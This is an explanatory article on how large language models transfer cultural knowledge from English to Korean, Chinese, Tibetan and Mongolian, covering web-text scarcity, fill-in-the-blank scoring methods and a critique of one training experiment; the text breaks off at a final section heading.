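# Uneven transfer of cultural knowledge from English to low-resource languages in large language models

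## What does it mean for cultural knowledge to pass between languages in a model?

In cross-lingual transfer, a language model uses in one language something it learned from text in another. A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and the largest part of that text is usually English. English text also describes the culture of people who speak other languages, including their festivals, food and history. If a fact of this kind appeared only in the English training text and the model can still recall it in the language of the people concerned, cultural knowledge has passed from one language to the other.

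Suppose a model's English training text includes articles explaining that the Tibetan calendar groups years into cycles of sixty, and the model correctly completes the English sentence "The Tibetan calendar counts years in cycles of ...". Engineers then train the same model on Tibetan text until it can continue Tibetan sentences, and they give it the same incomplete sentence in Tibetan. The Tibetan version is about the same fact but shares no words or letters with the English one. Whether the model now produces the Tibetan word for "sixty" depends on whether its training connected the two languages.

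### How a model learns a language

Pretraining is the first stage of a model's training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A token is the unit of text that a model reads, which can be a word, part of a word, a character or a single byte. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that did. A model learns a fact such as the sixty-year cycle only because doing so improves its predictions in passages that mention it.

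Continual pretraining is further training of the same kind on new text, used here to teach an English model another language. The new text can include parallel sentences, which are sentences paired with their translations. When the English and Tibetan versions of a sentence appear side by side in one document, the English helps the model predict the Tibetan, so training rewards any link between them.

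Such a link can carry knowledge because of how models store meaning. A model represents each token in its context as a long list of numbers. *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (Sedova, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that multilingual models tend to give similar lists to expressions with similar meanings, whatever the language. If the Tibetan phrase for "cycle of years" has a list similar to that of the English phrase, what the model learned to predict after the English phrase may also work after the Tibetan one. If the lists are very different, the model may retain the English fact but not use it to answer a question in Tibetan.

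### What the tests count as culture

In this field, cultural knowledge means only those facts about a community's customs, history, calendar, food, arts and institutions that can be tested by questions with right and wrong answers. Zhang, Liao and Feng (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Cultural Knowledge*, studied four communities: Koreans in South Korea, Han Chinese, Tibetans in China and Mongols in China. Their Korean questions come from CLIcK, an existing test of Korean language and culture. For the other three communities, they wrote questions based on *Ethnic Minorities in China*, a Chinese-language book about history and customs.

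This kind of definition leaves out much of what most people would call culture. A test writer can easily ask which grain Tibetans roast to make tsampa flour and accept only "barley". It is hard to write a good question about how firm the dough should feel in the hand, or whether a young guest should refuse the first cup of tea. Values are harder still to test, because members of one community disagree about them and no answer key could resolve that. Test writers also tend to leave out customs that differ from one valley to the next, because each question needs a single correct option. A model could therefore answer every question correctly and still say something that offends a Tibetan user.

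### Three ways to get the answer right

Suppose that after its Tibetan training, the model picks "sixty" from four options in a Tibetan question about the calendar. It may have learned the fact from the new Tibetan text, where an almanac or encyclopedia article would be enough. In that case, it would have answered just as well if its English text had never mentioned Tibet.

Or it may have carried the fact over from English. In that case, the model learned the answer from English text and used its training on Tibetan text to interpret the question.

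The model may also have guessed. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, and surface cues can raise that rate. "Sixty" may be the number that most often follows the word for "cycle" in Tibetan text, or the other three options may fit the sentence's grammar badly. A model that had learned about the sixty-year cycle of the Chinese calendar could also answer correctly without having learned anything about the Tibetan one.

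Sedova and colleagues define cross-lingual knowledge transfer as a model's ability to use knowledge acquired from data in one language when it performs a task in another. A correct answer in Tibetan counts as transfer from English only if the model used knowledge it learned from English text, not if it learned the fact from Tibetan text or guessed. If a model retrained without any English passages about the Tibetan calendar still answers a question about the calendar the same way in Tibetan, the original answer did not depend on those passages.

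When a fact appears often in English and only once in Tibetan, the English passages may make the Tibetan one easier to learn, so the model's knowledge of the fact in Tibetan can come partly from each language. Language skill also affects the results, since a model may have learned a fact and still fail a question about it because it cannot process the Tibetan. Zhang and colleagues point out that when scores on cultural questions rise during continual pretraining, the gain could come from better command of the language or from transferred knowledge. A rising score in Tibetan is therefore weak evidence of transfer. Because training a new model to test each fact would be too expensive, Zhang and colleagues estimate transfer over a whole set of questions by comparing two training runs on the same text. The bridged run places each sentence next to its translation, while the unbridged run separates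 the two.

### How much text each language has

A low-resource language has little digital text available for training, however many people speak it. The makers of commercial models seldom publish the exact mix of languages they train on, but open collections show roughly how much text the web can supply. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell et al., 2025) reports how many documents remained in each language after cleaning web crawls from 2012 to 2023. The collection holds about 10.5 billion documents, according to the totals in *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev et al., 2025). The last two columns below are calculated from the counts for each language.

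| Language | Documents | Share of all documents | English documents per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.39 billion | 42% | 1 |
| Chinese (simplified and traditional characters) | 1.40 billion | 13% | 3 |
| Korean | 38.9 million | 0.37% | 113 |
| Mongolian (Cyrillic script only) | 2.12 million | 0.02% | about 2,070 |
| Tibetan | 27,440 | 0.0003% | about 160,000 |

Korean counts as a high-resource language in this research, but fewer than one in 250 documents in the collection are in Korean. Chinese has 36 times as many documents as Korean, and Korean has roughly 1,400 times as many as Tibetan. Speaker numbers do not explain these differences. Faroese has fewer than 100,000 speakers but about 240,000 documents, nearly nine times as many as Tibetan.

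The exact shares depend on the unit counted and the collection. Tibetan documents in this collection average about 9,800 characters and English ones 3,900, so English outweighs Tibetan by about 64,000 to one in characters, compared with 160,000 to one in documents. Oepen and colleagues put English at 55% of the 30 trillion tokens in their newer release, 35% in the older one and 78% in FineWeb, another widely used collection. *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (Vaughan, 2025) puts Korean at 0.78% of the September 2025 crawl by Common Crawl, a foundation whose web archive feeds most open training collections. That is about twice the Korean share in the table. Counting websites instead of documents, W3Techs puts English at 49.5% in mid-August 2026 (*Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, 2026) and Mongolian below 0.1% (*Usage statistics of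 Mongolian for websites*).

Counts for small languages also include errors from the software that labels each page's language. When native or fluent speakers checked samples for Oepen and colleagues, between 66% and 75% of the texts labeled Bosnian were in another language, mostly Serbian. They did not check Tibetan or Mongolian. Tibetan shares its script with Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, so the software could confuse the two. These errors do not change the broad picture, in which the gaps are factors of hundreds or thousands.

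Wikipedia, a popular source of training text because it is dense with facts, is similarly uneven across languages. In December 2026 the English edition had about 7.3 million articles, the Chinese 1.6 million, the Korean 776,000 and the Mongolian 29,000. Zhang and colleagues judged the Tibetan and Mongolian editions too small to train on and instead used a collection built for minority languages in China.

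More Tibetan text exists than is available on the open web. *Tibetan Language and AI* (Huang, Tashi and colleagues, 2025) describes a curated collection of more than 11 billion tokens and another of 72 gigabytes, which includes privately digitized material and machine translations. The Tibetan part of the web collection in the table is about 0.8 gigabytes, assuming three bytes per character. But much of the publicly available text is religious or historical. The largest public archive holds over 200,000 volumes of canonical works, mostly in a classical style. Training on such text would expose a model to a lot of Buddhist doctrine, but presumably to much less about everyday subjects such as school timetables or weekday cooking.

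### Why scarcity makes transfer matter

Transferring facts from English would add little to what a Korean model learns about Korean festivals. Tens of millions of Korean documents are available, and most facts that a test would cover probably appear in them, many repeatedly.

Sedova and colleagues argue that when text in the target language is scarce, a model must get most of its knowledge from the high-resource language. They estimate that even languages usually considered high-resource have only 1 to 10% as much public web text as English, and note that truly low-resource languages can have less than one billion tokens. They are mainly concerned with science and common sense, which a model can readily learn from English text. Cultural knowledge may also have to come from English, even though one would expect a community's own writing to be the best source on its customs. A small body of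 text can easily omit a particular custom, or mention it once in passing, while an English encyclopedia or travel book explains it at length. Transfer may then be the only way for the model to answer questions about that custom in the community's language.

### Tibetan and Mongolian

Tibetan belongs to the Tibeto-Burman branch of the Sino-Tibetan family. According to Huang and colleagues, more than six million people speak it in China, India, Nepal and Bhutan. Its script dates from the 7th century, when King Songtsen Gampo commissioned it for translating Buddhist texts from Sanskrit. Each consonant letter can take vowel marks, and other letters sit above, below and beside a root letter to form a syllable. The spoken language has three large dialect groups, Central (Ü-Tsang), Khams and Amdo, whose speakers often cannot understand one another. They share a classical written language, so the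 text a model learns from can differ noticeably from what people say at home.

Mongolian is written mainly in Cyrillic in Mongolia, while Mongols in China use the traditional script, which runs vertically. Letters in the traditional script change shape with their position in a word, and the spelling leaves many distinctions of sound and grammar unmarked, so a single written form can have several readings. *CoPiT* (Bayarsaikhan, Kim and Chang, 2026) describes Cyrillic Mongolian text as relatively plentiful and text in the traditional script as extremely scarce. Mongolia is trying to revive the traditional script. Its 2015 language law, in a version that took effect on January 1, 2025, requires national and local government to use both scripts.

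The two scripts share no letters, so a model receives them as separate bodies of text, even where the sentences are identical when read aloud. The 2.12 million web documents and 29,000 Wikipedia articles counted above are all in Cyrillic, and the web collection has no separate entry for the traditional script. Zhang and colleagues studied the Mongols in China, a population of 6.3 million, and hence the traditional script, which has less text. The Tibetan population of China is similar in size, at 7.1 million. Both population figures count members of an ethnic group, some of whom may not speak or read its language.

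In the four-language experiment, English knowledge passed noticeably into Korean and Chinese, but much less evidently into Tibetan and Mongolian, the two languages that might be expected to gain the most from it. All four languages use non-Latin scripts and none is related to English, so neither fact alone explains the difference. The researchers supplied parallel sentences for every language. Knowledge also moved from Tibetan and Mongolian into English, so some working connection between the languages existed. It is unclear why so little moved in the other direction.

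## How do fill-in-the-blank questions measure cultural knowledge?

A cloze question is a statement with a blank and a short list of candidate answers. Researchers put each candidate into the blank, calculate the probability the model assigns to the completed sentence, and take the most probable version as the model's answer, rather than having the model write a reply. The contrast between Korean and Chinese on one side and Tibetan and Mongolian on the other is a difference in scores on these questions.

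### Scoring one question

An example from Zhang and colleagues reads "In the Tibetan calendar, a leap month is inserted every ____ years", with the candidates "one", "two", "three" and "four". Each candidate produces one complete sentence, and for each sentence the researchers compute the perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model. For a sentence $s$ of $l$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(s)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l}\log P(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})\right)$$

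Here $P(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$ is the probability the model assigns to token $i$ given the tokens before it. The less probable a token is, the more negative the logarithm of its probability. The formula averages these logarithms, reverses the sign and exponentiates the result. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

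The numbers in this table are invented. They assume that each completed sentence has 14 tokens.

| Candidate | Sum of log probabilities | Average per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | −46.2 | −3.30 | 27.1 |
| two | −43.4 | −3.10 | 22.2 |
| three | −42.0 | −3.00 | 20.1 |
| four | −44.8 | −3.20 | 24.5 |

"Three" has the lowest perplexity, so it counts as the model's answer, and it is correct to the nearest year. The eleven tokens before the blank are the same in all four sentences and add the same amount to each sum, so the differences come only from the candidate and the words after it. The perplexities look close together because the average includes all the shared tokens, but the sentence with "three" is about four times as probable as the one with "two".

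Zhang and colleagues took their scoring scripts from *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023), which ranks candidates by the average log probability itself. Both methods put the candidates in the same order.

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model ranks the right candidate first. It doesn't depend on how far ahead that candidate is, and it doesn't change when the right answer climbs from fourth place to second. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) therefore also records the probability of the right answer for models early in their training, since that probability can rise long before the answer ranks first.

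### Why small models get this kind of question

Zhang and colleagues trained models with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), using only English Wikipedia for pretraining, the first stage of training. Such a model can continue a text but has not been trained to follow instructions. If it is told to answer a question with a letter from A to D, it may fail even if it has learned the relevant fact, because it has not learned to follow the instruction. A cloze (fill-in-the-blank) question only requires the model to continue a text, which it learned to do in pretraining.

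Qian and colleagues tested this choice on models with two billion parameters. In Norwegian and Finnish, where they could compare formats, cloze questions gave a more useful signal for small models, while lettered multiple choice became more competitive as models grew. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday knowledge in more than 100 languages, similarly uses cloze scoring for models without instruction training and has the rest write out an answer. It also warns that cloze questions can be hard for an untuned model unless a few solved examples come first.

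Choices about question format and scoring can decide which model looks better. Qian and colleagues scored six Norwegian models under two reasonable setups that differed in format and in several scoring details. The two rankings were largely reversed, and the model that ranked highest under one setup ranked lowest under the other.

### From LAMA to natively written questions

The method goes back to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* by Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019). To build their test, LAMA, they turned database entries into sentences such as "Dante was born in ____", using one handwritten template for each kind of fact. They then measured how highly each model ranked the right answer among about 21,000 words. Every answer had to be a single token, which ruled out many names. BERT, which learns by restoring hidden words, did best of the models they tested.

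*Multilingual LAMA* (Kassner, Dufter and Schütze, 2021) used machine translation to extend the test to 53 languages. It limited the candidates to the right type of thing, such as cities for a birthplace, and averaged log probabilities so that an answer could have several tokens. On those longer answers, limiting the candidates raised average accuracy from 3% to 17%. In 32 of the 53 languages, a multilingual version of BERT scored less than 60% of its English score on the same facts. The model also tended to favor the country associated with the language of the question. When asked in Italian where something was created, it most often answered Italy. This bias is a problem for a cultural test because it would often produce the right answer.

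Yin, Bansal and colleagues (2022) extended the method to customs in *GeoMLAMA*. They asked about things that exist everywhere but differ between countries, such as the color of a wedding dress, and changed only the country named in the sentence. The set has 3,125 prompts in English, Chinese, Hindi, Persian and Swahili. Eleven models mostly scored between 30% and 40%, 2 to 15 points better than guessing. Models often answered questions about a country more accurately in another language than in the country's own.

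Later test writers tried to adapt the questions to models that process text from left to right and so predict the answer without the words after the blank. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) criticized older sets for placing many blanks in mid-sentence and for including facts with several right answers. Its own set, KLAR, covers 17 languages and puts the answer at the end, after the words "The answer is:". *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) reported that a manual check found wrong answers and translation errors in KLAR.

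Scoring the whole sentence also works when the blank is mid-sentence, because a badly fitting candidate makes the words after it less probable. This suits languages such as Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, where the verb normally comes last. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) scored whole sentences in Persian, so the blank could go wherever it sounded natural. They had a native speaker write five Persian templates for each kind of fact instead of translating English ones.

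### Comparing two languages

The simplest method is to compare a model's accuracy in the two languages. But a model can have equal accuracy in both while answering completely different questions correctly, such as 50 in English and a different 50 in Tibetan.

Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, therefore followed each question across languages. They looked for Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, wrote 384 questions from them and translated each into the other 11. Their overall score is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly both in the article's language and in the other one. Their transfer score leaves out the questions that the model already failed in the article's language:

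$$\text{transfer score}=\frac{\text{number right in both languages}}{\text{number right in the first language}}$$

Models can rank differently on the two scores. Gemini 2.0 Pro led GPT-4o on the overall score, 41.6% to 38.8%, but trailed it on the transfer score, 65.0% to 67.0%. Goldman and colleagues warn that a weak model can get a high transfer score by answering the same few questions correctly in every language.

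The transfer score is also based on the assumption that the model did not learn the fact separately in the second language. In *LiveCLKTBench*, Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2025) argue that the lack of a Wikipedia article in that language does not guarantee this. They choose films, songs and sports matches from at least six months after the end of a model's training data, train the model on documents about them in one language, and ask it questions in the others.

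Qi and colleagues wanted a measure of agreement that does not depend on being right. Their RankC compares the full order in which a model ranks the candidates in two languages. For a question with $N$ candidates, the score is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\,P@j,\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{N-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{N-k}}$$

where $P@j$ is the share of the top $j$ candidates that the two lists have in common. The weights $w_j$ fall quickly, so the top of the list matters most. RankC is the average over all questions.

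In their example, a model ranks the possible original languages of *The Godfather* as Italian, English, Russian when prompted in English, and as Italian, Russian, English when prompted in Spanish. The two rankings share their top candidate, one of their top two, and all of their top three, so the score is 0.67 × 1 + 0.24 × ½ + 0.09 × 1 = 0.88. The score is high even though the model makes the same mistake in both languages, ranking Italian first when the film is in English.

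Two unrelated rankings have an average RankC of about 0.38 with four candidates and 0.16 with ten. The average of 0.25 that Qi and colleagues found for BLOOM-3b, a multilingual model, on questions with about ten candidates therefore shows less agreement than it seems to. Papers also define RankC differently. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) keeps the original definition, but Oji and colleagues use "RankC" for a Spearman correlation, on which unrelated rankings average zero.

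The next table shows three imaginary models answering the same 100 four-option questions in English and Tibetan. All its numbers are invented.

| | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 70 | 70 | 30 |
| Right in Tibetan | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Right in both | 42 | 42 | 24 |
| Transfer score | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Tibetan accuracy where English was wrong | 60% | 27% | 9% |
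| RankC | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

Model P has the best Tibetan accuracy. Model R has the best transfer score and RankC, although it barely beats guessing and mostly makes the same mistakes in both languages. Models P and Q have equal transfer scores but probably reached them differently. Model P does as well in Tibetan on the questions it failed in English as on those it got right, as one would expect if it had learned the facts from Tibetan text. Model Q falls almost to chance on the questions it failed in English, so its Tibetan answers seem to depend on its English knowledge. Oji and colleagues therefore report this extra row of the table alongside the transfer score. But some facts are easier than others in every language, which can produce Model Q's pattern without any transfer.

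### What can distort a score

To correct for guessing and make tests with different numbers of options comparable, researchers can subtract the chance level from a model's score and divide by the difference between a perfect score and chance. A score of 40% on a four-option test then becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 20%. Short tests are still affected by luck. On 300 four-option questions, a model that only guessed would score between about 20% and 30% in 95 of 100 attempts, so confirming a difference of a few points requires more questions or repeated training runs. A model can also score above chance without training in the language being tested. Oji and colleagues gave Persian questions with five options to a model trained only on English and code, and it got 26% right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The score of such a model is a better baseline than the calculated chance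 level.

Each additional token lowers the probability of a sentence, so comparing summed log probabilities favors short candidates. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over tokens, but it can overcorrect. Suppose the shared part of a Tibetan sentence has 90 tokens and a log probability of −180. One candidate adds 10 tokens with a log probability of −18, and another adds 20 tokens with a log probability of −20. The sentence with the shorter candidate is about seven times as probable, but perplexity favors the longer candidate because its sentence averages −1.82 per token, against −1.98 for the shorter one.

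The numbers in that example are invented, but the lengths are realistic. In Zhang and colleagues' questions, an answer option in the Tibetan set averages 14.6 tokens in Tibetan and 3.0 in the English version. The Mongolian options average 20.5 tokens. The software that divides text into tokens splits these scripts into very small pieces. Once a model has read the first pieces of a word, the rest are often easy to predict.

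*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes the option of dividing a candidate's score by its length in bytes instead of tokens. This removes the influence of the software that splits text into tokens, though a long word may still gain from its length. No single correction works best for every test and language. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for English tests, compares the corrections on 15 models before choosing one for each test. *DCAD-2000* (2025) reports that for multilingual tests the best choice depends more on the language than on the task. Test writers can avoid much of the problem by writing candidates of similar length.

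A model can also score a word higher just because the word is common. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) describes this as confusing a likely answer with likely wording. In an example from Yin and colleagues, a model scores "knives" above "chopsticks" in a sentence about eating in China because "knives" appears more often in its training text. They correct for this by scoring each candidate again in the same sentence without the country and subtracting that score from the first, which leaves the effect of mentioning China.

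Translated templates can produce sentences that no native speaker would write. The Russian template for "was born in" has a masculine verb, which is wrong for a woman such as the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya. Semenov and Sennrich (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, replaced such sentences with machine translations of the whole English sentence and tested the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. Accuracy rose from 58% to 67% in Czech and from 51% to 59% in Russian, but did not change in Croatian. Kassner and colleagues had seen only small gains from correcting templates, but they corrected the template rather than the finished sentence and used an older kind of model, so the two results do not really conflict.

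Grammar can also reveal the answer. The Korean subject marker has one form after a consonant and another after a vowel, so a fixed marker after the blank may fit only one candidate. It is safest for a native speaker to write or translate each whole question and read it with each candidate in the blank.

Easy distractors inflate scores in a similar way. If a question asks where an Iranian poet was born and offers Shiraz, Oslo, Lima and Toronto, a model only needs to connect a Persian name with Iran. Oji and colleagues wrote a harder set in which the wrong answers for an Iranian's birthplace are other large Iranian cities, and scores fell in both languages. A Tibetan question needs distractors that someone with only a general idea of the Himalayas could not rule out.

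A model may recall a fact under one wording and miss it under another, so Petroni and colleagues regard a score from a single template as a lower bound on what a model has learned. Yin and colleagues added four paraphrases of each prompt, and Oji and colleagues averaged over their five templates, across which the standard deviation of accuracy was at most 5.2 points. Testing several wordings matters most in low-resource languages. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) found that answers to individual questions varied far more in these languages when the prompts and settings changed slightly.

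Better scoring cannot make up for a poor selection of facts. The 625 prompts per language in GeoMLAMA cover only 16 concepts, and Yin and colleagues left out festival names because some languages rarely use them. They kept only the answers that a majority supported in a survey with 33 responses from five countries, which would exclude a minority's custom. Test writers can ask members of a community to choose the topics as well as verify the answers, and can report results by topic. They can also accept more than one answer, as Yin and colleagues do by counting both rice and bread as the staple food of Iran.

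### Open questions and ordinary multiple choice

In ordinary multiple choice, the model reads all the options and replies with a letter. It can compare the options, and the researcher runs it only once per question instead of once per candidate. But the model must match letters to answers, and the order of the options may affect its choice. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) therefore lists the options once in their original order and once reversed. In a cloze test, the order cannot affect the result because the model processes each candidate without seeing the others. Qian and colleagues also tried a hybrid, which shows all the options without letters and scores the full text of each.

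An open question has no answer options, so guessing rarely succeeds and there are no distractors to write badly. The task also resembles what users do, but the answers are harder to mark. A correct answer may use another spelling or sit inside a long sentence, so Goldman and colleagues had a second language model compare each reply with the source text. That works only if the second model reads the language well. Zhang and colleagues translated Tibetan and Mongolian documents into Chinese before having a model judge whether they supported a fact, because the models available to them did poorly in the original languages. For these languages, open questions still need human markers or a carefully checked translation.

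Cloze scoring needs the probability of every token, which the makers of many commercial models do not provide. Researchers therefore tend to use cloze questions for small models they have trained themselves and the other formats for commercial ones. Scores from different formats are not directly comparable, because 30% on four-option cloze questions is barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while a model that scores 30% on open questions produced those answers without any options to choose from.

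## What did the experiment on Korean, Chinese, Tibetan and Mongolian find?

Zhang and colleagues presented their experiment in a short paper at the July 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They found more transfer from English into Korean and Chinese than into Tibetan and Mongolian. But the effects were small, and in Korean the model's accuracy stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing.

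### One English model, four new languages

Zhang and colleagues trained a model from scratch so they could trace where a fact came from. It used the architecture of Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small, openly available model with half a billion parameters.

For the English stage, the researchers used all of English Wikipedia, about 5 billion tokens, and deleted every non-Latin character. They did this because Wikipedia articles often print a foreign name in its own script next to the English spelling, and the model could have learned links between the languages from those names before its training in Korean or Tibetan began. For the same reason, they kept Latin letters out of the text in the other languages.

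They then trained the English model further on each language for 1,500 steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of half a million tokens and the training software adjusts the parameters once. Each run therefore used 750 million tokens, or 15% of the English amount. Half of the text was monolingual and half was parallel sentences.

Every language had the same number of tokens, regardless of how much text it has on the web. Those tokens covered less content in Tibetan and Mongolian, because words in these languages take up more tokens.

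### What the difference between two runs measures

In the bridged run, the researchers put each sentence and its translation into one document, each preceded by the name of its language. In the unbridged run, they made the two separate documents and shuffled them into the rest of the text. The model could therefore see a sentence while predicting its translation only in the bridged run.

The parallel sentences need not state the tested fact. For example, a model might learn from English Wikipedia that Tibetans make tsampa from barley. If a parallel sentence about a harvest links the English and Tibetan words for "barley", the model may use that link to answer a Tibetan question about tsampa.

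Zhang and colleagues tested both runs on the same questions in two languages. Writing $A$ for accuracy, their estimates of transfer for Tibetan are

$$T_{\text{English}\to\text{Tibetan}}=A^{\text{Tibetan questions}}_{\text{bridged}}-A^{\text{Tibetan questions}}_{\text{unbridged}}$$

$$T_{\text{Tibetan}\to\text{English}}=A^{\text{English questions}}_{\text{bridged}}-A^{\text{English questions}}_{\text{unbridged}}$$

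If accuracy on the Tibetan questions rose from 25% to 30% in the unbridged run and to 33% in the bridged run, the model would owe five points to the Tibetan text itself and three to the link with English. (These numbers are invented.)

Unlike a simple before-and-after comparison, this one holds the text constant, but it may still underestimate or overestimate transfer. Some knowledge could pass between the languages without parallel sentences, for example through numerals or similar patterns of ideas in the two bodies of text. The run without parallel sentences would then include some transfer, and the difference between the runs would be too small. Translations also make a language easier to learn, so a model that sees the English for each Tibetan sentence may simply become better at Tibetan and make better use of facts it read in Tibetan. The difference would then be too large.

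The design can't fully separate transfer from language skill, though Zhang and colleagues present it as doing so. One check would be to compare the two models' perplexity on ordinary Tibetan text, which would be lower for the bridged model if it had learned the language better. Another would be to test both models on facts that English Wikipedia doesn't contain, since any gain there would have to come from something other than the English articles.

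### Where the questions came from

The Korean questions are based on *CLIcK*, an existing test by Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024). It has 1,995 questions, of which 1,345 are about culture and the rest about the Korean language. Some come from official exams, and GPT-4 wrote others from a textbook for immigrants. Four native speakers checked the questions and kept only those on which they all agreed. The test defines "culture" broadly, as 362 of the culture questions are about law, politics or the economy. Most of the law questions come from a civil service exam on the constitution.

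Zhang and colleagues kept only cultural questions of at most 300 characters, with answer options of at most 30, because longer ones would mostly test reading comprehension. GPT-4o rewrote each question as a statement with a blank and translated it into English, and the researchers checked the translations. The final set had 598 questions. They report four answer options for each, but CLIcK also includes questions with five, and they do not explain how they handled the extra option. If some questions kept all five, guessing would score slightly less than 25%.

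For the other three cultures, they gave GPT-4o the chapter on each group in the Chinese book *Ethnic Minorities in China*, one paragraph at a time, and asked it to write multiple-choice questions. To help it write believable wrong answers, they also gave it paragraphs about other ethnic groups on the same topic. A question about a Mongolian wedding could then include another group's real wedding custom as a wrong answer, which is harder to rule out than an invented one.

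Native speakers from each community judged whether the questions described their culture faithfully. They accepted all of the Chinese and Tibetan questions and said 2% of the Mongolian ones misrepresented their culture. Native speakers recruited at universities then translated the questions from Chinese into Tibetan and Mongolian, for about one dollar each. GPT-4o made the English versions, which the researchers checked.

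The Korean and Chinese questions are in the same language as their source, while the Tibetan and Mongolian ones are translations from Chinese. Even careful translations can contain correct but unusual sentences, which are harder for a small model. This could lower the scores in Tibetan and Mongolian, the two languages where little transfer appeared.

The number of Mongolian questions is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report 598 Korean, 328 Chinese, 268 Tibetan and 552 Mongolian questions in the text of their appendix, but their table of statistics gives 276 for Mongolian and the same numbers for the other three languages. Elsewhere they give a range of 276 to 598, which matches the table's Mongolian figure but leaves out the 268 Tibetan questions. Since 552 is exactly twice 276, the larger figure may count the English and Mongolian versions separately, so 276 is more likely to be the number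 of different questions.

### The results in each language

Zhang and colleagues tested the models repeatedly during training and published the results as eight graphs, two for each culture. Each graph has one curve for the bridged run and one for the unbridged run. The researchers describe the gaps between the curves in words and do not list the accuracies.

| Culture | Questions in the community's language | Questions in English |
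|---|---|---|
| Koreans | Notable gap in favor of the bridged run | Clear gap; the bridged run kept improving |
| Han Chinese | Notable gap in favor of the bridged run | Clear gap |
| Tibetans | Less evident gap | Clear gap; the bridged run kept improving |
| Mongols in China | Less evident gap | Clear gap; the bridged run kept improving |

On questions about Korean culture asked in Korean, the bridged run did better than the unbridged run, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as transfer from English. Accuracy on these questions stayed between about 23% and 27%. They report a similar advantage for Chinese. They describe the advantage as "less evident" in Tibetan and Mongolian, but do not say it was absent.

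The English questions showed a clear gap for every culture. The model already knew English well, and the bridges could give it access to facts from its new Korean, Chinese, Tibetan or Mongolian text. For Tibetan and Mongolian, knowledge transferred more strongly into English than from English, which is the asymmetry in the paper's title.

However, the bridged run can outscore the unbridged run on the English questions either by improving on the starting accuracy or by losing less of it. Models tend to lose some of their English when they train on another language. Suppose accuracy in English starts at 40%, falls to 36% in the unbridged run and rises to 42% in the bridged run. Four points of the six-point gap come from a loss that the bridged run avoided, and only two from a gain over the starting level. Zhang and colleagues suggest that incoming knowledge made up for the forgetting. Parallel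 sentences might also help a model retain its English without adding any new facts.

Better retention alone would not raise accuracy above its starting level, so the continued improvement in the Korean, Tibetan and Mongolian experiments is better evidence of knowledge transfer than the gap by itself. Zhang and colleagues do not report such an improvement for Chinese.

The result for English is a little surprising given the order of the sentences. In the example document that Zhang and colleagues print, the English sentence comes first. A model predicts text from left to right, so this order trains it to use English when predicting the other language. If all the documents had this order, none directly trained the model to use Tibetan when predicting English, yet knowledge seems to have moved more readily from Tibetan to English than from English to Tibetan.

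### How much could be luck?

The standard error is the typical amount by which a score would vary between equally good sets of questions. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions it is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p=0.25$, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points for the 598 Korean questions, 2.4 for the 328 Chinese ones and 2.6 for the 268 Tibetan ones. For Mongolian, it is 2.6 points with 276 questions or 1.8 with 552. These figures are calculated from the question counts because Zhang and colleagues report neither standard errors nor a significance test.

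A model that guessed on all 598 Korean questions would score between 21.5% and 28.5% in about 95 of 100 attempts. Every score on both curves of the Korean-language graph falls within this range, so no single score shows that the model had learned anything about Korean culture that it could use in Korean.

The model may still have learned something. A model can start below 25% if, for example, it tends to pick common words and the question writers used common words as wrong answers. A rise from 23% to 27% could then reflect some real learning. But the questions were probably too hard for a model of this size. Kim and colleagues tested open models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on the full set, using ordinary multiple choice, and the models scored only 10% to 50%.

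The curves also look steadier than the measurements behind them. Zhang and colleagues smoothed them with an exponential moving average and a weight of 0.8. In the usual form of this method, each plotted value is

$$s_t=0.8\,s_{t-1}+0.2\,x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the accuracy just measured and $s_{t-1}$ the previous plotted value. A new measurement supplies only a fifth of the point on the graph. If the errors at successive checkpoints (saved versions of the model) were independent, smoothing would cut their typical size to a third.

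Smoothing is a reasonable way to show a trend, but it can't correct for an unlucky choice of questions, because the models answer the same questions at every checkpoint. If the 598 questions happen to include several that suit the bridged model, that model will be ahead throughout training. A gap that lasts a thousand steps is therefore much weaker evidence than a gap across a thousand separate tests would be. If accuracy is still changing at the end of training, the last point of a smoothed curve also lags behind the final model's accuracy.

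### Testing the two runs question by question

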